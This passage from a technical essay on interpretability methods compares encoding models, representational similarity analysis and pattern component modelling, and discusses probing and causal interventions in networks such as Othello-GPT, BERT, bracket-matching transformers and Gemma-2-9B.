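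*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* describes a general form of this mistake, the single-model-significance fallacy, which is to treat one model's success as evidence for that model in particular. A significant correlation shows that two quantities are related, but not that the relation is linear. Similarly, if a model predicts some of a brain region's activity, the activity must depend on the stimuli, but not necessarily in the way the model specifies. Even a bad model can explain a statistically significant amount of variance, especially if it has many parameters. Researchers therefore need to test several models, measure how much of the explainable variance each one captures on new data, and check that the differences are statistically reliable. Naselaris and Kay (2015) similarly argued for using explicit models of representation to resolve the ambiguities of decoding.

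Naselaris and colleagues (2009) compared models of fMRI responses to natural scenes. One model described each scene by the outputs of Gabor filters, which respond to edges of a particular orientation and size at a particular place. Another described it by labels for what the scene contained. The filter model predicted activity in early visual areas but not in high-level ones, and the label model did the reverse. Without this comparison, one model's success in one area would have shown little more than that the area responds differently to different scenes.

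### Predicting the activations from a variable

Both of those models were encoding models. For each unit $j$, an encoding model of this kind predicts the activation as a weighted sum of features of the input:

$$\hat h_j(x) = \sum_{q} f_q(x)\,w_{qj}$$

The hypothesis supplies the features $f_q$, and the researcher fits the weights $w_{qj}$. The score is usually $R^2$, which here means the share of variance in the activations that the model explains on held-out inputs.

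Two variables can be equally decodable and still differ greatly in this share. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent variables that are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and suppose that

$$h = 3a\,u + b\,v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. A linear probe reads either variable perfectly. But the total variance is $9 + 1 = 10$, so $a$ explains 90% of it and $b$ only 10%. Similarly, when stimuli vary in both colour and orientation, researchers can decode either one from V1, according to *What multiplexing means for the interpretation of functional MRI data* (2023), but that doesn't reveal which accounts for more of the activity.

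The share of variance each variable explains depends on how the researcher scales the units. Suppose $a$ affects only the first unit, $b$ affects nine others equally, and $a$ explains more of the total variance. If the researcher rescales every unit to have the same variance, a common step before fitting, $a$ explains a tenth of the total and $b$ explains nine tenths, so the ranking reverses although the network is the same. Neither ranking shows which variable matters more to the network's output, since a later layer could rely entirely on a variable that explains little variance.

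### Dividing the explained variance

The variables in the example were independent, but features of real inputs usually vary together. Variance partitioning deals with this by fitting each set of features separately and then both together. Suppose set A alone reaches an $R^2$ of 0.60, set B alone reaches 0.55, and the two together reach 0.65. Then

$$\text{unique to A} = 0.65 - 0.55 = 0.10$$

$$\text{unique to B} = 0.65 - 0.60 = 0.05$$

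$$\text{shared} = 0.60 + 0.55 - 0.65 = 0.50$$

Each set looked successful on its own, but the two explain mostly the same variance. That shared 0.50 is compatible with the network encoding only A, only B, or a third variable related to both, so only the small share unique to each set distinguishes them.

Unique shares can wrongly suggest that the activations store two variables when the features are imperfect measurements of one. Suppose the activations store a single variable $y$ with a variance of 1, and A and B are two people's ratings of it, each with independent errors of variance 0.25. Each rating alone explains $1/1.25 = 0.80$ of the variance in $y$. Their average has half the error variance, so together they explain $1/1.125 \approx 0.89$. Each rating therefore has a unique share of about 0.09.

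The shared part can also be negative. If a unit computes $A - B$, where A and B have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, each alone explains 25% of the unit's variance and both together explain all of it, so the shared part is $0.25 + 0.25 - 1 = -0.50$. The shares are therefore better understood as the results of three comparisons than as literal portions of the activity.

Individual weights are even harder to interpret than shares. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* gives the example of a voxel that responds only to faces. Features unrelated to faces could still predict the voxel's activity if some combination of them tracks the settings in which faces appear. Conversely, if two features are equally informative, a penalty on large weights may reduce one of their weights to zero. The best remedy is to choose inputs in which A and B vary independently, so that little or no variance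 is shared.

### Comparing distances between patterns

Representational similarity analysis avoids fitting weights to individual units. The researcher measures the distance between the activation vectors for each pair of inputs and compares it with the distance each hypothesis predicts. For the days of the week, the three hypotheses predict very different distances. The table gives the squared distances for a line with neighbouring days one unit apart, a circle of radius 1, and a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for each day.

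| Pair | Straight line | Circle | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Monday and Wednesday | 4 | 2.45 | 2 |
| Monday and Thursday | 9 | 3.80 | 2 |
| Monday and Sunday | 36 | 0.75 | 2 |

The scale is arbitrary, so only the ratios within a column matter. Monday and Sunday are the most useful pair because they are the furthest apart on the line but neighbours on the circle. Ejaz, Hamada and Diedrichsen (2015) used distances in a similar way to study the cortical areas that control the hand and sense touch. Distances between the activity patterns for different finger movements matched how people use their fingers in everyday life better than they matched the muscle activity the movements require.

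Comparing distances penalizes a hypothesis for any structure in the activations that it leaves out. If the vectors for the days of the week lie on a circle but also differ in some unrelated way, that difference changes the distances and makes the circle fit worse. An encoding model with freely fitted weights can rescale or mix the features to match the activations, so the same features can do well in an encoding model and badly in a comparison of distances.

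A third approach, pattern component modelling, treats each unit's activity profile (its responses across all the inputs) as a random draw from a multivariate Gaussian distribution. Each hypothesis specifies the covariance of this distribution, and the researcher calculates how probable the recorded profiles are under that hypothesis. The only quantities to fit are the strengths of the signal and the noise, so the researcher can compare hypotheses with different numbers of features without correcting for complexity.

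### One matrix behind three methods

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, showed that these three methods test the same property of the activity. Let $U$ be a table of noise-free activity with a row for each input and a column for each of $P$ units. The second-moment matrix is

$$G = \frac{UU^\top}{P}$$

Its entry $G_{ik}$ is the product of a unit's responses to inputs $i$ and $k$, averaged over all the units. Squared distances, divided by the number of units, follow directly from it:

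$$d_{ik} = G_{ii} + G_{kk} - 2G_{ik}$$

In pattern component modelling, $G$ is the covariance that each hypothesis specifies. For an encoding model, let $M$ be the table of features for each input, and suppose the weights come from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and covariance $\Omega$. The model then predicts

$$G = M\,\Omega\,M^\top$$

The assumption about the weights is part of the hypothesis. The usual penalty on squared weights is equivalent to such an assumption. Without a penalty, an encoding model specifies only which activity profiles are possible, not which are likely. Once a model has as many independent features as there are inputs, every profile is possible, so all such models make the same predictions for those inputs.

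Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte compared encoding models, pattern component modelling and representational similarity analysis on simulated data for 5 finger movements, 31 combinations of fingers and 96 images. They generated data from a known hypothesis and counted how often each method preferred it to a rival. Without a penalty on the feature weights, encoding models did best with only 2, 3 and 5 features respectively, and adding more reduced their accuracy to chance. With a penalty, extra features improved accuracy. At their best, the three methods were almost equally accurate. Pattern component modelling beat the other two by between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points, but the simulated data followed its Gaussian assumptions exactly, so real data might not favour it.

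If two hypotheses predict the same $G$, none of the three methods can distinguish them. For example, suppose a network receives images of red and blue circles and squares. In one version, half of the units respond to colour and half to shape. In another, half respond to the sum of the two and half to the difference, scaled so that the total variance is the same.

| Unit | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square |
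|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Shape | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Difference | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |

Both versions have the same $G$. In each, the squared distance between two objects is 2 if they differ in one property and 4 if they differ in both. An encoding model gets the same total score on both versions, whether its features are colour and shape or their sum and difference. Diedrichsen uses the term "feature fallacy" for concluding from a model's success that the network encodes that model's particular features, when infinitely many other sets would have done equally well.

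The matrix also doesn't show which unit does what, or whether a few units or many contribute to a variable. In the example, researchers who study artificial networks could see the difference immediately by looking at the units one by one. Whether the difference matters depends on what receives the units' output. A neuron connected to only some of the units might receive colour in one version and a mixture of colour and shape in the other. A component that can take any weighted sum of all the units, as transformer components can, could read colour and shape equally well from both versions.

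### A different code that fits

Rotated features are an extreme case because they fit exactly as well as the real code. More commonly, a rival feature set fits moderately well because it is systematically related to the real code. Suppose a region has 17 units, one for each binary digit of the numbers from 0 to 99,999, and a researcher tries to predict their activity from the five decimal digits. The unit for the highest binary digit is on for numbers from 65,536 upwards, so the first decimal digit almost determines its activity, and a linear model explains about 68% of its variance. The unit for the lowest binary digit is on when the number is odd, and the model explains about 3% of its variance.

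The decimal model would identify numbers it had never seen more accurately than chance, because the relation between the two systems also holds for those numbers. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the region encodes decimal digits. The model's success does rule out an arbitrary relation between the code and the decimal digits, because an arbitrary relation learned from some numbers would not carry over to others.

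The same uncertainty affects research on how the brain represents meaning. Fernandino and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate how strongly words relate to colour, shape, sound, motion and action. An encoding model based on these five ratings predicted activity for new words in a network of brain areas involved in meaning, with an average accuracy of 61%. They suggested that the areas combine sensory and motor information. The areas might instead encode something that correlates with the ratings, such as which words tend to occur together, and this could produce the same result.

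A comparison can expose a wrong code only if it includes a better one. In the example with numbers, a binary model would explain all the variance. If nobody thinks of binary digits, the decimal model may beat every rival tried, and the main warning is then the variance it leaves unexplained. If the responses contain no noise and the model leaves 32% of one unit's variance unexplained, it is missing something about that unit.

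### Inputs on which the rivals disagree

Rival hypotheses are easiest to tell apart on inputs where their predictions differ, and ordinary test data may contain few of these. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial Stimuli*, faced this problem when comparing neural networks as models of how people recognise images. Networks that classify handwritten digits with almost no errors agree on nearly every ordinary test image, even if they use different features. A network might also be accurate for reasons unrelated to human vision. For example, it could distinguish pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment.

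They therefore created images on which two networks, $A$ and $B$, strongly disagree. For a chosen pair of digits $y_a$ and $y_b$, they scored an image $x$ by

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(y_a \mid x),\; 1 - p_A(y_b \mid x),\; p_B(y_b \mid x),\; 1 - p_B(y_a \mid x)\,\}$$

The score is high only if network $A$ detects the first digit but not the second, and network $B$ detects the second but not the first. Each image started as random noise, and its pixels were adjusted step by step to raise the score. At least one network must be wrong about the finished image, whatever people see in it. If people see neither digit, both networks are wrong, which happened with most pairs of networks trained only to classify.

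Thirty people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones for how likely each digit was to be present. Of nine models, the one that best predicted their ratings had learned what images of each digit look like and classified a new image by finding the digit that best explained it. In a second experiment, 60 people rated small images of animals and vehicles. Of seven models, the one that best predicted these ratings was a network trained both to classify images and to model which images are likely.

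Neither winner reached the noise ceiling. The ranking also changed when Golan and colleagues considered ordinary images alone, on which some networks trained only to classify did better than the overall winners. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on the mixture of images, and 88% of the images in the first experiment were controversial. The true model should have won on both ordinary and controversial images.

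The method carries over to hypotheses about activations, where it is cheaper, because the network itself settles the dispute. Given two encoding models, a researcher can search a large collection of texts for the inputs on which their predictions differ most,

$$\lVert \hat h_A(x) - \hat h_B(x) \rVert^2$$

then run the network on those inputs and see which prediction is closer. Negated statements served this purpose for truth and its rivals, and positions with White to move did so for the labels of Othello discs, though in both cases researchers had to work out by hand where the rivals would differ. An automatic search can go too far. If a hypothesis claims to hold only for ordinary English sentences, its failure on a meaningless string of characters is no evidence against it.

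Testing on new conditions is a milder way to find disagreements, and how much it reveals depends on how different the new conditions are. A linear decoder can use activity in the retina to tell particular photographs of cats from particular photographs of dogs, and it will succeed again on the same photographs, but this shows only that the photographs produce different patterns. Success with photographs of new cats and dogs is much better evidence that the activity separates cats from dogs, and success with drawings after training on photographs would be better still.

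Harder tests can also change which hypothesis seems best. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024) reports that the early layers of artificial networks predicted many recording sites in the visual area V4 very well, but models built on later layers often generalised better to images unlike those used for fitting. A researcher who tested only on familiar images might have preferred the early layers because they are simpler.

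### Directions or products in the Othello network

Two descriptions of the Othello network's activations fit about equally well, and one includes the other. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" use 192 separate directions, three for each of the 64 squares. In this description, the "mine" direction for one square has no particular relation to the "mine" direction for the next. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg asked whether the directions have a common structure.

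They used tensor product representations, which Smolensky introduced in 1990 to show how a network could store structured information such as which item fills which role. Here the squares are the roles, with a vector $r_s$ for each, and the three labels are the fillers, with a vector $f_c$ for each. Multiplying the vector for a square by the vector for its label gives a small matrix, and the sum of these matrices over all the squares describes the board:

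$$B = \sum_{s} r_s f_{y(s)}^\top$$

where $y(s)$ is the label of square $s$. The probe learns the vectors for squares and labels, along with a linear map that turns the activations into an estimate of $B$. It then scores each label $c$ for each square by

$$r_s^\top B f_c$$

After training, the vectors are fixed, so this score is a weighted sum of the activations. The tensor product probe is therefore a linear probe whose 192 directions must be built from shared parts.

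Lee and colleagues found that a probe with 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for labels matched the 99% accuracy of the ordinary linear probes with 58% as many parameters. Some of this saving comes from a redundancy in the linear probes, since three categories need only two independent directions per square. The table includes a linear probe without this redundancy.

| Probe | Parameters | Accuracy |
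|---|---|---|
| Linear, three directions per square | 98,304 | 99% |
| Linear, two directions per square | 65,536 | 99%, since it can make the same predictions |
| Tensor product, separate vectors for rows and columns | 65,670 | Near perfect |
| Tensor product, 52 dimensions for squares | 56,582 | 99% |
| Linear, cut to rank 80 after training | about 56,000 | 85% |
| Linear, cut to rank 120 after training | about 84,000 | 99% |

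The saving shrinks from 42% to 14% when measured against the linear probe with two directions per square, and the version with separate rows and columns saves nothing against that probe.

The last two rows are a test of whether the linear probes' weights are simply compressible. Lee and colleagues conclude that the tensor product probe is more than a generic compression, because cutting the linear probe to a similar size lowers its accuracy by 14 points. But they compressed the linear probe after training it, and they did so to preserve its weights as closely as possible, rather than its predictions. They trained the tensor product probe under its constraints from the start. A linear probe trained at rank 80 from the start might have scored well above 85%.

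Multiplying out the parts of the tensor product probe also recovered the ordinary linear probes. With 64 dimensions for squares, the match was almost perfect. This was expected, because a probe of that size can give every square its own dimension, so it only rearranges the linear probe's weights. With 56 dimensions the probe can't do this, but the directions still matched closely.

Unlike separate directions, the compressed probe has to describe 64 squares with 52 coordinates each and use the same coordinates to distinguish empty from occupied and mine from yours, so using it amounts to claiming that the network's representation has shared structure. One of the baselines weakens the support that the probe's 99% accuracy seems to give this claim. Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with artificial ones, each the sum of a random vector for every square and its label. These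 vectors have no shared structure, yet a tensor product probe trained on them was also 99% accurate. If that probe also had 52 dimensions, as the comparison implies, high accuracy at this size is not evidence of shared structure in the network.

The vectors the probe learned for the squares are better evidence. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board, a much higher share than for the baselines. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 24% for the random activations and 3% for a probe trained on boards with randomly chosen labels. The network's activations therefore partly reflect the layout of the board, beyond what the form of the probe and the statistics of real games produce alone.

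This geometry has to be read with some care, because the vectors are not unique. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$r_s^\top B f_c = (A r_s)^\top (A^{-\top} B) f_c$$

so the probe could transform all the square vectors, compensate in its map from the activations and make identical predictions. The similarities between squares would generally change. The training procedure penalises large weights, which favours some versions over others, so the penalty again forms part of the hypothesis. The researchers trained the baselines in the same way, and the difference between 54% and 24% remains informative. But ordinary linear probes might also have similar directions for neighbouring squares. If they do, the geometry is evidence for some shared structure without being evidence for products of squares and labels.

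Edits to the network's activations worked with both kinds of probe, so they do not show which hypothesis is correct. Lee and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim the network itself uses tensor products. A measure such as description length might favour the smaller probe, but the network could still compute the board differently from the way that probe reads it out.

The more specific hypothesis would gain support if it passed a test it could fail. Suppose a researcher trains the compressed probe on 63 squares with all three labels, then fits only the vector $r_s$ for the remaining square, using only whether that square is empty. If squares and labels really combine as products with shared coordinates, the same vector should also distinguish "mine" from "yours" on that square, even though the probe was never trained on those labels there. The hypothesis of separate linear directions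 doesn't predict this. Neighbouring discs often belong to the same player, so the probe could succeed partly by using information about the neighbours. The test would therefore need the same baseline of random activations on real boards. If the probe did no better on the network than on the baseline, there would be little reason to prefer the products to a plain list of directions.

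## Testing whether the network uses what a probe reads

A probe hypothesis can outperform every alternative and still describe something the rest of the network doesn't use. Neuroscientists faced this problem first. They can rarely edit a brain's activity precisely, so they looked for indirect signs of use.

### Patterns that go with correct answers

Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, looked for a link between response patterns and correct answers in a shape-judgement experiment, as a sign that the brain uses those patterns. An object's category could be decoded from both the early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, but only the lateral occipital pattern was stronger when people answered correctly.

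As Ritchie and colleagues pointed out, such a correlation does not prove that the brain uses the pattern. If people's attention drifted during the experiment, the pattern in the lateral occipital cortex would be clearer and their answers better on attentive trials, even if another area produced the answers. The lateral occipital cortex might also receive feedback from the area that makes the decision, in which case the decision would cause the pattern.

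A missing correlation can also mislead. The lateral occipital cortex gets much of its visual information from the early areas, so destroying the patterns in the early areas would probably ruin people's answers. But if those patterns are clear enough on every trial and the errors arise later, their strength will not vary with accuracy.

### Weights do not show where the signal is

Another tempting shortcut is to look at which voxels or units have large probe weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed why this fails, with an example of the same form as the truth probe's two activations. One channel measures a signal $s$ plus a disturbance $n$, such as the heartbeat, and another measures only the disturbance:

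$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

As before, the best weights are $(1, -1)$, so $x_2$ gets as much weight as $x_1$ although it contains no signal.

A linear classifier can even give more weight to a channel without signal than to one with it. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two conditions differ only in the first channel, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The first channel's correlation with the condition is 0.83 and the second's is 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition.

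To find out where the signal appears, they convert the weights $W$ into a pattern $A$:

$$A = \Sigma_x\,W\,\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ that of the decoder's outputs. With a single output, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with that output. If $s$ and $n$ are independent and have variances of 1 and $\sigma^2$, the example gives

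$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \\ \sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which correctly puts the signal in the first channel alone. For a single output, weights and pattern generally agree only when the channels are uncorrelated, which real recordings almost never are. The pattern is also only as good as the decoder. If the decoder has picked up a confound, the formula returns the confound's pattern.

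Researchers often edit an artificial network's activations along a probe's weights, so the difference affects what the edit does. The table shows several edits to $x_1$ and $x_2$, treated as two units. The two additions each raise the probe's output by $\delta$.

| Edit | First unit | Second unit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $s + n$ | $n$ | |
| Add along the pattern | $s + n + \delta$ | $n$ | Raises $s$ by $\delta$ |
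| Add along the weights | $s + n + \delta/2$ | $n - \delta/2$ | Raises $s$ by $\delta$ but lowers $n$ by $\delta/2$ |
| Remove the component along the weights | $n + s/2$ | $n + s/2$ | Leaves part of $s$ in both units |
| Remove the component along the pattern | $0$ | $n$ | Removes $s$ and one copy of $n$ |
| Subtract the probe's output along the pattern | $n$ | $n$ | Removes only $s$ |

Adding along the weights also changes $n$, so if later layers respond to $n$, the output may change for reasons unrelated to the signal. Removing the weight direction spreads the signal to a unit that did not contain it, and if $s$ and $n$ have equal variances, a new probe could still predict $s$ with an $R^2$ of 0.2. The last edit needs both vectors because it uses the weights to measure the signal and the pattern to subtract it. Edits along probe weights worked in Othello-GPT, but they are unreliable when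 a probe has to cancel strong disturbances.

### Causal conclusions without interventions

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) works out which causal claims encoding and decoding models can support when nobody intervenes on the brain. The rules depend on whether the experimental condition comes before the brain activity, as a stimulus does, or after it, as a response does. They also depend on statistical tests of whether a feature of the activity varies with the condition and whether that feature improves decoding when all the other measured features are already available.

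| Varies with the condition | Improves decoding | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause of the response |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

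Decoding alone is inconclusive about causal relations in every case. For example, the channel $x_2$ improves decoding of a stimulus that does not affect it. A feature that the stimulus does affect can also add nothing to decoding, because another feature already carries the same information.

An encoding model supports a firm positive conclusion only for stimuli. The experimenter can choose stimuli at random, so nothing in the brain can have caused them, and any feature that varies with them must be an effect of them. Experimenters can't randomise responses this way, so when a feature varies with a response, an unmeasured process may have caused both, as attention might have done in the lateral occipital cortex.

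The rules assume that causal effects never cancel exactly and that the researcher has enough data to detect every dependence. "Direct" means direct relative to the measured features, since an unmeasured step may lie between cause and effect.

Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to electrical brain recordings from people who were told either to rest or to plan an arm movement. Rhythms over sensorimotor areas, visual areas, or both appeared to respond directly to the instruction. Activity in some higher areas, including the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex, varied with the instruction but added nothing to decoding, so it was probably an indirect effect of the instruction.

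A network's activations come after the input and before the output, so both halves of the table apply. A researcher can establish which activations the input affects by varying it at random. But the input also affects the output, so an activation that varies with the output may not cause it. Researchers can test this in an artificial network because they can set the activations themselves.

### Properties the task never required

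Before testing directly whether a network uses a variable, researchers can check whether a probe's score depends on the variable being useful for the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) did this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, with networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built a training set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. They built similar sets with only singular subjects or only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on the same number of ordinary examples.

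They then probed all the networks with sentences in which the property did vary. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the results for one design, a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

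Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues used random initial vectors and trained on the full dataset, accuracy for tense in this design fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which was still above chance. In a further comparison, accuracy was again about the same whether or not tense had varied in training (63.8% and 63.1%).

They also trained a network to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" after the first letter in a random half of the strings. This did not affect the answer, but a probe could still detect the inserted letter well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with fewer activations, perhaps because they had less room for information irrelevant to the task.

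Nothing in these experiments rewarded the networks for discarding the extra information, so it is unsurprising that they kept some. The results do not show whether the networks trained on ordinary examples used tense. A score of 83% cannot be used to decide this, because a network that had no use for tense scored the same.

### Necessity, sufficiency and predicted changes

"The network uses this variable" can mean several things, which different interventions test. If removing the variable makes a behaviour fail, the variable is necessary for that behaviour. If adding the variable to a run that lacks it produces the behaviour, the variable is sufficient, given the rest of the activations.

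The most specific claim predicts the new output. Let $F$ be the part of the network after the edit, $z$ the variable and $r$ everything else about the input. If an edit changes $z$ to $z'$, then

$$F\bigl(h_{z \to z'}\bigr) \approx \text{the correct output for } (z',\, r)$$

For a network that makes systematic mistakes, the comparison should be with its own output for such an input instead of the correct one.

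| Claim | Intervention | Result that supports it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Remove the variable | The behaviour fails, and comparable random removals do less harm | The removal damages something else, or a second copy takes over |
| Sufficient | Add the variable | The behaviour appears, and random additions of equal size do not produce it | The edit works by a route the network does not normally use |
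| Changes the output as predicted | Replace one value with another | The output fits the new value and nothing else changes | The edit changes a related variable with the same consequences |

Ravichander and colleagues point out that removing a variable is more informative when the network's performance does not drop. In that case, if the removal was complete, the network does not need the variable at that point for that task. If performance does drop, the removal may also have taken out other information.

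### Removing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT's word predictions depend on grammatical properties by removing information about those properties from its activations. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the activations, removed the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier did appreciably better than always giving the most common answer. This procedure, called iterative nullspace projection, removes only linearly decodable information. The researchers then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

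Removing hundreds of directions could damage any network, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. With no directions removed, BERT predicted the word correctly 94% of the time, largely because the word was visible in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
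| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between how accurately a probe decoded a property and how much removing that property hurt the network's performance. The beginnings and ends of phrases were about as easy to decode as parts of speech, but removing them did no harm, while removing parts of speech did a great deal of harm. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase boundaries are enough to show that a high probe score does not imply that the network uses the property.

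The fall from 94% to 7% is weaker evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations than it appears. The procedure removed nearly all of the 768 activations BERT has per token at this point in the network, and a random removal of the same size reduced accuracy almost as much. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, both removals reduced accuracy to 4.7%.

They also checked whether removing the property had removed other information. They gave the correct value of the property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%. Because they retrained the output layer, this check shows that the damage could be repaired but doesn't show that the removal affected only the chosen property.

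The kinds of mistake BERT made are more specific evidence. With the word hidden and the 12-tag part of speech removed, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In one set of examples, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number that BERT replaced with nouns or verbs rose from 200 to 3,982. General damage would also lower accuracy, but would be less likely to turn function words into nouns and verbs.

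The result for phrase boundaries holds only for the last layer, where the researchers removed them after most of BERT's processing. When they hid the word BERT had to predict and edited earlier layers, removing phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle of the network. In the same setting, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at the last layer, although probes could read them accurately only towards the end. The layer with the best probe score may therefore be a poor place to test whether the network uses a property.

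*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the original removal procedure with two less destructive ones. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the class averages. LEACE is designed to prevent linear prediction while changing the activations as little as possible. For a single target variable, it subtracts the best linear probe's output along the pattern, as in the last row of the toy example. In two of the three cases tested, removing random directions hurt performance more than the original procedure did, so the original procedure gave no evidence that the network used the property in those cases. The newer methods remove fewer directions, and they did more harm than their random controls. Performance also recovered better with these methods when the researchers supplied the correct property again.

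### Bracket depth and the matching bracket

It is hard to know which variables a network should need for natural language. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, therefore used nested brackets, whose rules are fully known. Each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed bracket, as in "([{}])". The depth is the number of unclosed brackets, which in this example goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 as each bracket is read. The distance between two brackets is the number of steps between them in the nesting tree.

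The networks were transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. Those trained on the harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types and a depth of up to 18, chose the right closing bracket more than 99.8% of the time when the two brackets in a pair were at least ten positions apart. Linear probes predicted depth in these networks with an $R^2$ between 0.71 and 0.89.

Removing the depth directions from the activations did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions. The attention head in the second layer put over 98% of its weight on the matching opening bracket, and blocking that connection reduced accuracy by 96.7 percentage points. Blocking a randomly chosen connection reduced it by 1.4 points.

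The distance probe gave a similar result at first. On the main version of the task, removing two, four or eight of the probe's directions lowered performance by at most 1.5 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 20, 30 and 49 points respectively. Removing 32 of the 64 dimensions lowered it by 46 points with the probe's directions and 75 with random ones. At that point in the network, the output therefore depended less on the probe's directions than on random ones.

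As with BERT, the result applies only to the point where the edit was made. The probes read the final layer's output, after the attention head has already found the matching bracket, so an edit there cannot show whether the head needed depth or distance to find it. Sharma and colleagues tested this by removing the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors whose products determine where attention goes. The attention weight on the matching bracket then fell by 0.78 to 0.89. Keeping only those directions also did harm, so they were necessary but not sufficient for directing attention. The researchers conclude that attention probably uses the decodable geometry. Removing random directions had been very destructive elsewhere in these networks, so a comparison with random directions would be needed to show how specific this effect is.

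The network may also use depth in ways the researchers did not measure. Accuracy on matching pairs measures whether the network picks the right type of closing bracket, which does not depend on depth. Depth does matter for other predictions, because in the training data a sequence can end only at depth zero, and at the maximum depth the next bracket must close. The researchers could have tested for this use by measuring how removing depth changed the probabilities of ending the sequence or opening another bracket.

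They also tested sufficiency with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They replaced an opening bracket with one of the wrong type, so that the network chose the wrong closing bracket, and then restored activations from the original run at the position where it had to choose. Restoring them before the second layer's attention did not help, which shows that the necessary information had not yet reached that position. Restoring them afterwards corrected every answer, but the researchers acknowledge that this result was certain in advance, because nothing from other positions can affect the output after that step.

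Networks trained on the same task sometimes used different connections. One network trained from a different random start found the matching bracket in its first layer instead. The researchers also trained four networks to make a verb agree with its subject in simple English sentences. Blocking the second layer's connection from subject to verb reduced three of them to chance. The fourth also passed the information through its first layer, and failed completely only when the researchers blocked both connections. Blocking only one would have made that connection look unnecessary.

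### Parts of a truth probe

A probe direction can affect the output even if many of the features that make it up do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues in Gemma-2-9B, which they instructed to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and removing it changed the model's answer for 18% of statements.

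They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and again by a gradient-based estimate of how strongly small changes in each feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. When the researchers repeated the test, choosing the features on half of the data and testing them on the other half, the gap was narrower. Removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features changed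 8.5%.

The table compares sets of 16 features, averaged over five repetitions. The last column is the relative change in the probe's output.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
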